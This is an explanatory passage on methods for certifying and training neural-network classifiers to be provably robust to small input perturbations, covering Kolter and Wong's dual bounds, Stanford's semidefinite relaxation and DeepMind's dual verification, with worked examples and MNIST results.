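Kolter and Wong treated the input to each neuron in the second hidden layer as if it were the network's final output. The dual calculation then gives an upper bound on that input, and the same calculation with the opposite sign gives a lower bound. Both use only the first layer's triangles, which are already available. The resulting bounds define the second layer's triangles, which are used to compute bounds for the third layer, and so on up to the class scores.

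Ehlers had also used the relaxation to refine the bounds, but with a solver. Ehlers's verifier first computes rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which treats each neuron's inputs as independent and adds up their extreme values. It then solves two linear programs per neuron, one for each end of the range. The Carnegie Mellon network would require 9,608 programs for a single image. Kolter and Wong avoid all of them by fixing α. Because the backward pass is linear, they can use matrix operations to bound all the neurons in a layer together.

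Looseness in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer. A loose bound in an early layer makes that layer's triangles taller, which widens the ranges in the next layer and may make more of its ReLUs count as unstable. The bounds are still sound at every depth, because the triangle contains the ReLU's true behavior for any valid ℓ and u.

### The bound inside the loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, depends on the scores only through the margins. If $m_{y'}$ is the margin of wrong class y′, the loss is $\log(1+\sum_{y'} e^{m_{y'}})$, which rises with every margin. Putting the certificate $\overline m_{y'}$ in place of each margin therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

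$$
\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1+\sum_{y'\ne y} e^{\,\overline m_{y'}}\Big).
$$

With two classes and no hidden layer, this is exactly the robust logistic loss of the linear classifier. With more classes, the bound can be even looser, because each wrong class may reach its highest margin at a different perturbation, while a real attacker has to choose a single perturbation. Kolter and Wong proved the inequality for every loss that increases with the wrong classes' scores, decreases with the right class's score, and does not change when all scores shift by the same amount.

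The right-hand side is the training loss. It consists of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, so automatic differentiation can compute its gradient with respect to the weights, including the weights' effect on every ℓ and u.

In the first section, adding 2 to both ReLU inputs of the example network and adjusting the constant made the network easier to verify. The gradient of the certified loss leads to the same change. If we add an amount β between 0 and 2 and subtract 2β from the constant, the true worst margin is still −0.7, but the certificate becomes

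$$\overline m = 0.3 - 0.5\,\beta .$$

Gradient descent on the certified loss will raise β. Once β passes 0.6, the input has a certificate, and at β = 2 both ReLUs are stable and the bound equals the true value. Adversarial training would not push β upward, even with a perfect attack, because the worst-case loss stays the same as β rises.

### Results

For MNIST, Kolter and Wong used a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 ReLUs before the output. After ordinary training, the network's error rose to 81.68% under the PGD attack at ε = 0.1, and the bound could not certify any test images. After certified training, the network had a clean error of 1.80% and a PGD error of 4.11%, and no attack within the same radius could raise its error above the certified error of 5.82%. The first version of the paper, in November 2017, had reported a certified error of 8.4%.

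They also tested the method on three other datasets: Fashion-MNIST, which has small grayscale pictures of clothing; HAR, where a network has to recognize human activities from a smartphone's motion sensors; and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ε | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, certified training | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 5.82% |
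| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 40.67% |

Kolter and Wong's paper gives inconsistent figures for SVHN and HAR. For SVHN, the main results table lists a certified error of 40.67% and a PGD error of 33.74%, but the running text gives 42.09% and 34.52%. For HAR, a second table lists 22.80%. The figures above are from the main table, and the differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

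MNIST was the favorable case. On Fashion-MNIST, certified training more than doubled the clean error, and on SVHN two images in five had no guarantee even at a radius of 0.01. This is probably partly because the certificate penalizes large weights. As Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, the term $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ acts as a regularizer, often strong enough to make many of the network's weights exactly zero.

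Kolter and Wong could not say how much of the gap between 4.11% and 5.82% was due to missed attacks and how much to a loose bound. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) later measured both in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* by running an exact verifier on Kolter and Wong's own MNIST network. The verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust on all the others. PGD had therefore missed 27 vulnerable images out of 10,000, while the certificate had failed on 144 robust ones. The triangles do not account for all 144 failures, because Tjeng and colleagues required every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, whereas Kolter and Wong's box also includes impossible values, such as a black pixel made darker by 0.1.

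The bound is much looser at larger radii. Tjeng and colleagues also trained the same architecture with the Carnegie Mellon group's published code at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and again determined the status of every test image.

| ε | Clean error | PGD error | True worst-case error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
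| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Their clean error at ε = 0.1 is slightly higher than the 1.80% that Kolter and Wong reported. At ε = 0.4, the certified bound is 13.5 percentage points above the true error, and the PGD estimate is almost 10 points below it.

The exact verifier also shows how training had changed the network. For an average test image at ε = 0.1, only about 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable, compared with about 546 in a network of the same shape that Tjeng and colleagues trained against PGD. β has the same effect in the small example. The effect depends closely on the radius used in training, since the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once ε exceeded about 0.102.

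It is less clear whether certified training made the network more robust than adversarial training would have. The PGD-trained network had a lower clean error, 0.96%, but its worst-case error is known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%, because the verifier ran out of time on some images. It may have been as robust as the Carnegie Mellon network or considerably less so. Certified training clearly made the network easier to check. The exact verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the Carnegie Mellon network and 136 seconds for the PGD-trained one.

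### Cost

Training on MNIST took about five hours on one GPU, which Kolter and Wong estimated was roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Most of the computation goes into finding the lower and upper bounds, ℓ and u, for the hidden neurons. The final backward pass adds little because it runs the dual network only once for each wrong class.

The method can add up the effect of the biases on a later layer by sending a single combined vector through the network. But the term $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ requires a separate vector for every input coordinate, because it sums the absolute values of the coordinates' effects, and effects of opposite sign would cancel if the method combined them first. The last term of the certificate keeps only positive parts, so it requires another vector for every unstable ReLU.

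An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, and the trained network has about 121 unstable ReLUs, so the method sends roughly 900 vectors through the network for each image, while ordinary training sends one. That fits the reported slowdown. An SVHN image has 3,072 coordinates, and a wider network is likely to have more unstable ReLUs and to require more computation per vector. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong and colleagues removed this limit in May 2018 by estimating the two sums from random projections.

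### The detector

Kolter and Wong's check works on inputs without a label, so a deployed classifier can use it to detect attacks, raising an alarm whenever the predicted class lacks a certificate. The check catches every attack that changes the prediction while staying within the radius, but it also raises false alarms.

On MNIST, the network misclassifies 1.80% of the test images, and 5.82% are either misclassified or lack a certificate. The difference, 4.02% or 402 of the 10,000 images, consists of unperturbed digits that the network classifies correctly but the detector still flags. Going by the exact results of Tjeng and colleagues, roughly 250 of these do have an adversarial example within the radius, so a tighter bound could stop the detector from flagging only the other 150 or so.

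An attacker can also cause alarms on purpose. If the original image has a certificate at radius ε, no change within that radius can alter the prediction. But the detector checks a new box around the altered image, and that box can reach as far as 2ε from the original, where the certificate doesn't apply. The detector might therefore reject an answer that is still right. If the attacker changes a pixel by more than ε, the detector may also accept a wrong answer.

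## How did the Stanford method use a semidefinite program?

Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford bounded how fast the margin can change, whereas Kolter and Wong bounded the set of outputs that an attacker can reach. If the margin of a wrong class is −2 and no allowed perturbation can raise it by more than 1.5, the input is safe.

Their network has one hidden layer. Let W be the weights of that layer and v the output weights of the wrong class minus those of the right class. With constants b and a for the biases, the margin is

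$$f(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx + b) + a ,$$

where σ is the activation function. The argument works for any σ whose slope stays between 0 and 1, so it covers the ReLU and also the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. (The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, which makes the bound on the change four times smaller.) The method replaces the worst-case margin with a larger quantity, then replaces that with a larger one again, until it reaches one that a computer can find efficiently.

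### The steepest slope in the box

The first step is the inequality behind Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, with p = ∞:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x) + \varepsilon \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_1 .$$

The bound holds because the straight line from x to x + δ stays inside the box, and the gradient at each point on the line determines how fast the margin changes there.

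In the example network, the gradient is (2, 0) where both ReLUs are active, (1, 1) or (1, −1) where only one is, and zero where neither is, so its ℓ1 norm never exceeds 2. With ε = 1, the margin can therefore rise by at most 2, from −2.7 to −0.7, which is the true worst case.

### Gradient masking

Using only the gradient at x itself would take much less computation, but it would give an estimate rather than a bound, and training could lower the estimate without removing adversarial examples. For example, if we subtract 0.1 from the input of each ReLU in the example network and change the constant from −2.7 to −1.5, both ReLUs are inactive at the nominal input. The gradient there is zero, so the estimate is that no perturbation changes the margin of −1.5. But at the corner (1, 1) the first ReLU outputs 1.9 and the margin is +0.4, so an adversarial example exists. A training penalty on the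 gradient at x would not remove it, because the penalty would already be zero.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradient near the data no longer helps an attacker find adversarial examples, but they still exist. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues reported it in large image classifiers that had been adversarially trained with a fast attack that takes a single step along the gradient at the data point. They point out that such training can succeed either by making the network robust or by making its loss so curved near the data that the single step fails to find adversarial examples.

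Their measurements on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 point to the second outcome. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a stronger, iterative attack found on an ordinary version of the network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradient was a poor guide to the loss a little further away, although it had not vanished, since its average norm was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10). Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused more errors in the trained network (36.3%) than perturbations computed from its own gradient (26.6%).

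*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) later proposed measuring this curvature by comparing a network's outputs near a data point with a linear approximation made at that point. If a defense increases the approximation error, single-step attacks may fail even though the network is no more robust.

The Stanford bound uses the steepest slope anywhere in the box, not just the slope at x. A network that is flat at x but steep a short distance away therefore gets a large bound, and training on the bound reduces the slope there too.

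### A quadratic program

To find the steepest slope exactly, one would have to know which combinations of active and inactive ReLUs occur in the box. By the chain rule, the gradient at any point is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_i$ is the slope of hidden unit i at that point (for a ReLU, 1 if active and 0 if inactive). Raghunathan and colleagues let every $s_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others and of the input. Writing $A = W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)$, for d inputs and m hidden units, they get

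$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_1 \;\le\; \max_{s\in[0,1]^m}\|As\|_1 \;=\; \max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d} t^\top A\,s .$$

The equality holds because choosing the best sign $t_j$ for each coordinate gives the sum of absolute values. The result is a quadratic program because it multiplies unknowns together.

The quadratic program no longer contains the input x, so one calculation works for every image. But the bound then includes slopes that don't occur near the image, or anywhere at all. If we subtract 2 from the input of each ReLU in the original example network, both ReLUs stay inactive across the whole box. The margin is then −2.7 everywhere, but the quadratic program still allows it to rise by 2.

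The Stanford bound does not depend on the hidden biases either. In the previous section, raising both ReLU inputs by β tightened the Carnegie Mellon certificate. The same change has no effect on the Stanford bound, so training can reduce it only by changing the weights.

When the slopes can vary freely in the original example, the program maximizes $|s_1+s_2| + |s_1-s_2|$. This is twice the larger slope, so the program's value is 2 and the margin bound is still −0.7.

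Quadratic programs of this kind are hard to solve. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that theirs resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If each point gets the label +1 or −1 according to its group, an edge between i and j runs between the groups when $y_i y_j = -1$, so MAXCUT also maximizes a quadratic function of unknowns between −1 and 1. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) later proved in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* that the Stanford program is NP-hard too.

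### The semidefinite relaxation

The Stanford group followed the approach that Michel Goemans and David Williamson had used in 1995 to find a good approximation to MAXCUT. This approach replaces each ±1 label with a vector of length 1 that can point in any direction, and replaces each product of two labels with the dot product of their vectors.

In a triangle, for example, any division of the three corners into two groups cuts at most two of the three edges. The semidefinite program replaces the corners with unit vectors and counts an edge as (1 − p)/2, where p is the dot product of its two vectors. The total is highest when the vectors are 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −1/2, so each edge counts as 3/4 and the total is 2.25. This is an upper bound on the true answer of 2 because the program also allows the vectors to point in just two opposite directions, which represents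 a real division.

The dot products of a set of vectors $y_1, y_2, \dots$ form a symmetric matrix P, where $P_{ij}$ is the dot product of $y_i$ and $y_j$. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0, which means that $z^\top P z \ge 0$ for every vector z. This holds because $z^\top P z$ is the squared length of $z_1y_1 + z_2y_2 + \dots$, which cannot be negative. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix is the dot-product matrix of some set of vectors. In the triangle, the condition rules out a dot product of −1 for all three pairs at once, since z = (1, 1, 1) would then give $z^\top P z = 3 - 6 = -3$.

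A semidefinite program maximizes a linear function of the entries of the matrix P, subject to linear constraints and the requirement that P be positive semidefinite (P ⪰ 0). The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, so standard solvers can find the maximum efficiently.

To put their problem in this form, Raghunathan and colleagues first replaced each slope s by (1 + s)/2, where the new s runs from −1 to 1. They then collected the constant 1, the signs t and the slopes s into one vector y with d + m + 1 entries. The quantity to maximize becomes

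$$\tfrac12\,t^\top A(\mathbf 1+s) \;=\; \tfrac14\, y^\top M y, \qquad
y=\begin{bmatrix}1\\t\\s\end{bmatrix},\qquad
M=\begin{bmatrix}0 & (A\mathbf 1)^\top & 0\\ A\mathbf 1 & 0 & A\\ 0 & A^\top & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

(The Stanford paper prints M with the constant attached to t instead of s, evidently a slip. Wang and colleagues give a consistent version.) The product $y^\top M y$ equals ⟨M, yyᵀ⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding entries of M and yyᵀ. The matrix yyᵀ is positive semidefinite and has no diagonal entry above 1. If P may be any matrix with those two properties, the result is the semidefinite bound:

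$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta)\;\le\; f(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\max_{P\succeq 0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le 1}\langle M,P\rangle .$$

For the example network, let e be the unit vector that stands for the constant 1, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the unit vectors for the two slopes. With the best choice of vectors for t, the bound on the sum of the two ReLUs is the maximum of

$$\tfrac12\big(\|2e+s_1+s_2\| + \|s_1-s_2\|\big).$$

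If all the vectors lie along one line, the expression is at most 2, as in the quadratic program. But if $s_1$ and $s_2$ point 45 degrees to either side of e, the two lengths are 2 + √2 and √2, and the expression reaches its maximum of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin bound is then −2.7 + 2.41 = −0.29, so the input is certified, although the Carnegie Mellon bound of +0.3 failed to certify it.

Wang and colleagues proved that the semidefinite value is at most about 1.783 times the quadratic one, whatever the weights. Their proof uses an inequality that the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck published in 1956. In the example the factor is 1.21. Replacing the true slopes with free ones has no such limit on how much it can loosen the bound. When both ReLUs were inactive across the box, the bound was nonzero even though the true slope was zero. So when the Stanford certificate is extremely loose,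 the cause must lie mainly in the steps before the semidefinite relaxation.

### The dual and the training objective

Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would have taken far too long, so Raghunathan and colleagues turned to the dual problem, as Kolter and Wong had. Let D = d + m + 1 be the number of rows of M. For any vector c with D entries,

$$\max_{P\succeq 0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le 1}\langle M,P\rangle \;\le\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_{j}\max(c_j,0).$$

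Here $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or 0 if all its eigenvalues are negative. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix $B$ is the maximum of $z^\top Bz$ over all vectors $z$ of length 1.

To prove the inequality, we write M as the sum of M − diag(c) and diag(c). The diagonal part contributes the sum of the terms $c_jP_{jj}$, which is at most the sum of the positive entries of c because each $P_{jj}$ lies between 0 and 1. To bound the contribution of M − diag(c), we can write P as a sum of matrices of the form zzᵀ. The squared lengths of the vectors z add up to the sum of P's diagonal, which is at most D, so this contribution is at most D times the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c). The best choice of c makes the two sides of the inequality equal.

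In the example network, D is 5. With c = 0, the largest eigenvalue of M is √6, so the bound on the ReLU sum is 5√6/4, or about 3.06. This bound is valid but too loose, because it gives a margin bound of +0.36. With c = (2, 2+√2, √2, √2, √2), the eigenvalue term is zero and the entries of c add up to 4 + 4√2. The bound is a quarter of that sum, 1 + √2, which is the semidefinite optimum.

During training, c can therefore be one more set of variables that gradient descent adjusts along with the weights. With V for the output weights, the complete objective is

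$$\min_{W,V,c}\;\sum_n L(W,V;x_n,y_n)+\sum_{i\ne j}\lambda^{ij}\Big[D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M^{ij}-\mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})\big)+\sum_k\max(c^{ij}_k,0)\Big].$$

The first sum is an ordinary classification loss on the training images, which lowers the nominal margins. The second penalizes the slope bound for each pair of classes i and j, with weights λ that the trainer has to choose. The values of W, V and c at any training step yield a valid certificate without further optimization.

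Certifying a new image then takes almost no computation beyond the network's usual scores. If R is the slope bound for a pair of classes, the certificate is f(x) + εR. Because R does not depend on the image or on ε, the same numbers also give a safe radius for each image, which is the smallest value of −f(x)/R over the wrong classes. In the example, this radius is 2.7/2.41, or about 1.12, while the true limit is 1.35.

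The slowest part of training is computing the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. For MNIST, M has 1,285 rows, and each of the 45 pairs of digits has its own matrix. (Swapping the two digits reverses the sign of v, which reversing t undoes, so one matrix covers both orders.) To save time, the Stanford group picked one digit at random at each step and updated only the nine pairs that include it. They also gave more weight to pairs that more often produced the largest margin on the training images, and recalculated these weights every 20 passes through the data. This weighting improved both the certificate and the error under attack compared with equal weights.

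### Five networks on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues trained five networks with a single hidden layer of 500 units and tuned each for low error under the PGD attack at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Classification loss | What the training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | Nothing |
| Frobenius | Hinge | Penalty on the root of the summed squares of the weights |
| Spectral | Hinge | Penalty on the most that W can stretch a vector |
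| Adversarial | Cross-entropy | Loss on PGD examples with radius 0.3 |
| Semidefinite | Hinge | The dual penalty above |

The hinge loss is an alternative to cross-entropy that falls to zero once the right class leads by a fixed amount. The Frobenius and spectral penalties come from two simpler certificates, which bound the change in the margin by $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|W\|\,\|v\|_2$, using the corresponding norm of W. The factor √d appears because both certificates use straight-line distance, and the corners of the box are $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ from its center. In the example network, the spectral version bounds the ReLU sum by 2.83 and the Frobenius version by 4, so neither certifies the input.

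On MNIST too, the semidefinite certificate was tighter than the other two for all five networks. It was still far too loose to be useful on most of them, including the adversarially trained one. It was fairly tight on the Frobenius network, but PGD could fool that network easily.

Only semidefinite training produced a network with both a low error under PGD attack (about 16%, or 15% in one of the paper's tables) and a meaningful guarantee, which was that no attack within the radius could raise its error above 35%. Its error on unaltered test images was 4.2%. The networks trained with Frobenius and spectral penalties had errors above 35% against PGD alone. This comparison doesn't depend on PGD being a strong attack, since a stronger one could only raise those two networks' errors. The semidefinite network also held up well against two other attacks, although its training had used none of the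 three.

The dual variables made certification much faster. For a network trained another way, a general-purpose solver needed about ten minutes for each pair of classes, or around eight hours in all. For the network trained with the semidefinite method, the dual variables left over from training gave nearly the same certificate immediately, so the group could track the guarantee during training and use it to tune the settings.

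### Where the remaining error came from

The best network for comparison was a larger, four-layer convolutional network by Mądry and colleagues. It had no certificate, but the strongest of several attacks produced an error of only 11% at ε = 0.3, three times the Stanford radius. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed their own network's worse result mainly to its having only one hidden layer, rather than to the bound restricting it too much. Adversarial training, which involves no bound, had only reduced the error to 11% on the same small architecture at ε = 0.1, not far below the semidefinite network's 16%.

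This is reasonable evidence that the network's small size limited the robustness that either kind of training could achieve, but depth may not have been the main limit. In November 2018, the same group reported in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that an adversarially trained network with four fully connected layers had an error of 9% under PGD at ε = 0.1. A similarly trained four-layer convolutional network had an error of less than 3%, so the convolutions seem to have helped more than the extra layers.

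The argument also does not explain the gap between 16% and 35% for the semidefinite network itself, where depth plays no part. A different semidefinite relaxation in the November paper certified the same network at 20% on a sample of 1,000 test images, so most of the gap came from looseness in the original bound. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed this looseness to bounding the gradient across the entire input space, although a network may be steep only far from any real image.

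The derivation limits the method to one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the gradient contains a set of unknown slopes for each layer, and the signs t are a third set of unknowns. The expression to maximize then multiplies three unknowns together, which a matrix of pairwise products such as yyᵀ cannot represent directly. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they were already working on deeper networks. The relaxation they published in November handles these networks, but it bounds the behavior of the ReLUs instead of the gradient.

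## How did DeepMind's dual verification become a training method?

DeepMind's March 2018 verifier worked on networks of any depth with any activation function, but it could take minutes to check one image against one wrong class, which was far too slow for training. In May the team used a second network to do the slow part.

### The search for the largest violation

The DeepMind team treated robustness as one example of a specification, a condition that a network's outputs must meet for every input in a given set. Their verifier bounds how much any input in the set can violate the condition. For robustness, the violation is the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score.

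Let $z_0$ be the perturbed input and let $z_{i+1} = h_i(z_i)$ be the result of each step, where $h_i$ is either a linear layer or a layer of activation functions. The last vector, $z_K$, contains the class scores, and $c^\top z_K$ is the margin, with c as in the Carnegie Mellon method. The problem is then

$$
\text{maximize } c^\top z_K \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z_0-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad z_{i+1}=h_i(z_i)\ \ (i=0,\dots,K-1).
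$$

The equations make this hard because they tie all the layers together. A standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation drops them and instead adds each equation's mismatch to the objective, weighted by a vector of multipliers $\lambda_i$:

$$
\zeta(\lambda)=\max_{z_0,\dots,z_K}\; c^\top z_K+\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\lambda_i^\top\big(h_i(z_i)-z_{i+1}\big).
$$

Here $z_0$ must still lie in the box around x, and every other $z_i$ may take any value between lower and upper limits the verifier computed beforehand.

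The number ζ(λ) is a valid certificate for any multipliers. When the values $z_0,\dots,z_K$ come from an actual run of the network, every mismatch is zero and the expression equals the margin. The maximum is taken over a set that includes all such runs, so it cannot be lower than the worst-case margin, and candidates that break the equations can only raise it.

The limits on the hidden values are redundant in the original problem, but here they keep the maximum finite. Interval arithmetic provides them with little computation, and the verifier can tighten them by running the dual calculation on each hidden neuron, as in the Carnegie Mellon method.

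Once the equations are gone, the layers separate. Each hidden vector $z_i$ appears only in $\lambda_i^\top h_i(z_i)-\lambda_{i-1}^\top z_i$, so the verifier can maximize over one layer at a time. In an activation layer it can even take one neuron at a time, which leaves a problem with a single unknown:

$$
\max_{\ell\le z\le u}\ \lambda\,\sigma(z)-\mu z .
$$

For a ReLU, the maximum is at ℓ, u or 0, so the verifier only needs to compare three values. For a sigmoid, it is either at one end of the range or where the slope of the expression is zero. The slope is zero when $\lambda\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))=\mu$, which is a quadratic equation in σ(z). If an activation has no such formula, the verifier can cut the range into short pieces and bound the expression on each, as tightly as the user wants.

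### Choosing the multipliers

In the example network, call the inputs of the two ReLUs $a_1$ and $a_2$. Both range from −2 to 2. If we relax only the equations $a_1=x_1+x_2$ and $a_2=x_1-x_2$, and give both the same multiplier μ, the bound on the ReLU sum is

$$
\max_{a_1,a_2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)-\mu a_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)-\mu a_2\big]+\max_{x_1,x_2}\big[\mu(x_1+x_2)+\mu(x_1-x_2)\big].
$$

With μ = 0, nothing connects the ReLUs to the inputs, so each ReLU reaches 2 separately and the bound is 4, the crude value from the first section. With μ = 1/2, ReLU(a) − a/2 is at most 1, so the first part contributes 2. The second part is the maximum of $x_1$, which is 1. The total is 3, which gives a margin bound of +0.3, the same as the Carnegie Mellon method.

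Geometrically, the multiplier is the slope of a straight line. The one-dimensional maximization finds how far to raise that line so that it lies above the activation function throughout the range. At μ = 1/2, the raised line is the upper edge of the Carnegie Mellon triangle.

For μ ≥ 0, the expression equals max(4 − 2μ, 6μ), which falls to 3 at μ = 1/2 and then rises. This function is convex, as is the dual of any network. For fixed values of $z_0,\dots,z_K$ the objective is linear in the multipliers, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. The multipliers are also unconstrained, because a multiplier on an equation may have either sign. A simple subgradient method can therefore approach the best bound without getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

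The user can stop this procedure at any step, because the bound is valid at each one. Moving μ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the bound on the sum to 3.4, and overshooting to 0.6 gives 3.6, so the verifier can keep 3.4. If the network's constant were −3.5 instead of −2.7, the bound at μ = 0.3 would certify the input and the user could stop there. With the actual constant, no multiplier can certify the input. The team proved that for ReLU networks, the best multipliers only match the linear program that Ehlers had published.

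### New activations and new kinds of attack

The method is more useful when the activation is smooth. Suppose we replace both ReLUs in the example with sigmoids. The maximum of σ(x₁+x₂) + σ(x₁−x₂) is then 2σ(1), or about 1.462, which the attacker reaches at the input (1, 0). Zero multipliers give a bound of 1.762. With μ = 0.197, the slope of the sigmoid at 1, the raised line touches the curve where the attacker's best input puts both neurons, and the bound falls to the true maximum of 1.462. The bound will not always be exact, but a smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short range, so the bound should be tight when the radius is small.

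The team also proved two results for small radii that do not use the dual. Both apply to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, attacked within an ℓ2 ball. In the first, the attacker repeatedly computes the gradient at the current point and moves to the edge of the ball in that direction, starting from the original input. If the radius is below a certain threshold, this attack is guaranteed to converge to the true worst case. The threshold is higher when the gradient at the original input is large and lower when the gradient can change quickly. The second result replaces the margin with a quadratic approximation that a semidefinite program can maximize exactly. The approximation's error is at most a constant times the cube of the radius. Neither result covers the ReLU, whose slope jumps at 0.

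The dual also works for other kinds of attacker. The input $z_0$ enters ζ only through a linear function, so the attacker can be given any set of inputs over which a linear function is easy to maximize. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) in the first section, an attacker who may change every coordinate by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.35. An attacker who may change only one coordinate picks the one with the largest contribution and raises the margin by 0.2. Limits on the number of changed coordinates are combinatorial, but sorting the contributions is enough to find the maximum. If the inputs are the edges of a graph and the chosen edges must form a spanning tree (a set that connects all the points without loops), a textbook algorithm finds the maximum.

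### What the March verifier could certify

Since the dual gives no tighter bounds than Ehlers's linear program on ReLU networks, the team ran their main comparison on MNIST networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of an image and a wrong class. To see how loose the certified error was, they compared it with the error under an optimization-based attack.

In *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, a short summary of the work, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) call the bounds nearly tight up to a radius of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford semidefinite bound gave a useful result only on the smallest model, which had 20 hidden units. But nobody had trained these networks for the Stanford certificate, and without such training it had already been loose in Stanford's own experiments.

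At larger radii, the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon groups did better. They had meaningful guarantees at ε = 0.1, about 13 times the radius at which DeepMind's bounds were nearly tight. The DeepMind team acknowledged this and explained that the other groups' networks came from a different training procedure. DeepMind's verifier was meant to work on any network, however it had been trained.

They also applied it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each. They believed the resulting certified bounds were the first nontrivial ones on that dataset, though they called the quality of the model "rather poor". A nontrivial bound on the error has to be below 90%, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust and is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes. Wong and colleagues put DeepMind's certified error at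 80% for ε = 2/255, so the guarantee covered one image in five.

Two further experiments used specifications other than robustness. In the first, a network used the history of a GitHub repository to predict each day whether the repository would pass 40 commits (recorded changes) within 250 days. An attacker could alter the input features by up to 3% at each step. The verifier computed which predictions the attacker could force at each step, and dynamic programming then bounded how often the prediction could flip. In the second, the attacker could perturb two MNIST digits within a shared budget, and the verifier bounded how far the sum of the two predicted digits could be from the true sum. The team reported tight bounds on this task for a sigmoid network with two hidden layers.

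The March paper, which won the best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, checked networks only after they were trained. At 300 seconds for each of nine wrong classes, checking every image in the MNIST training set once could take a single machine more than five years.

Wong and colleagues also cite the March paper as work on verification, not robust training. Later accounts blur the distinction. In a 2019 DeepMind blog post, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues list their own team with Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich among the groups that trained on bounds. They cite both their training work and their verifier as "Dvijotham et al., 2018", so readers can easily mistake the two papers for one. DeepMind belongs on that list from May 2018, about seven months after the Stanford submission.

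### A second network that predicts the multipliers

In the May paper, Dvijotham and colleagues trained two networks together. The predictor classifies images. The verifier receives the predictor's hidden values for an image, along with the label, and outputs the multipliers. Computing the certificate then takes one pass through the verifier instead of hundreds of subgradient steps.

This can work because the best multipliers for different images have much in common. In March the verifier had to find them from scratch for each image, whereas a trained network can reuse what it learned from earlier ones. With w for the predictor's weights, θ for the verifier network's weights, P for the predictor and V for the verifier network, the objective for one wrong class is

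$$
\min_{w,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,L\big(P(x;w),y\big)+\kappa\log\big(1+e^{\,\zeta(V(z,y;\theta);\,x,\,w)}\big)\Big].
$$

The May paper prints the last term as log(1 + ζ), apparently omitting an exponential. As printed, the term is undefined for strongly certified inputs, where ζ is below −1. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, the second penalizes a high certificate, and κ sets the balance between them. The best setting was κ = 1 for MNIST and SVHN, which removes the ordinary loss, and κ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

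Both networks are trained to lower the same objective, whereas in adversarial training the attacker raises the loss that the trainer lowers. A gradient step on θ lowers the bound by finding better multipliers, and a step on w lowers it by making the predictor more robust or easier to verify. Because the dual turns the inner maximization into a minimization, ordinary gradient descent can update both networks in the same step.

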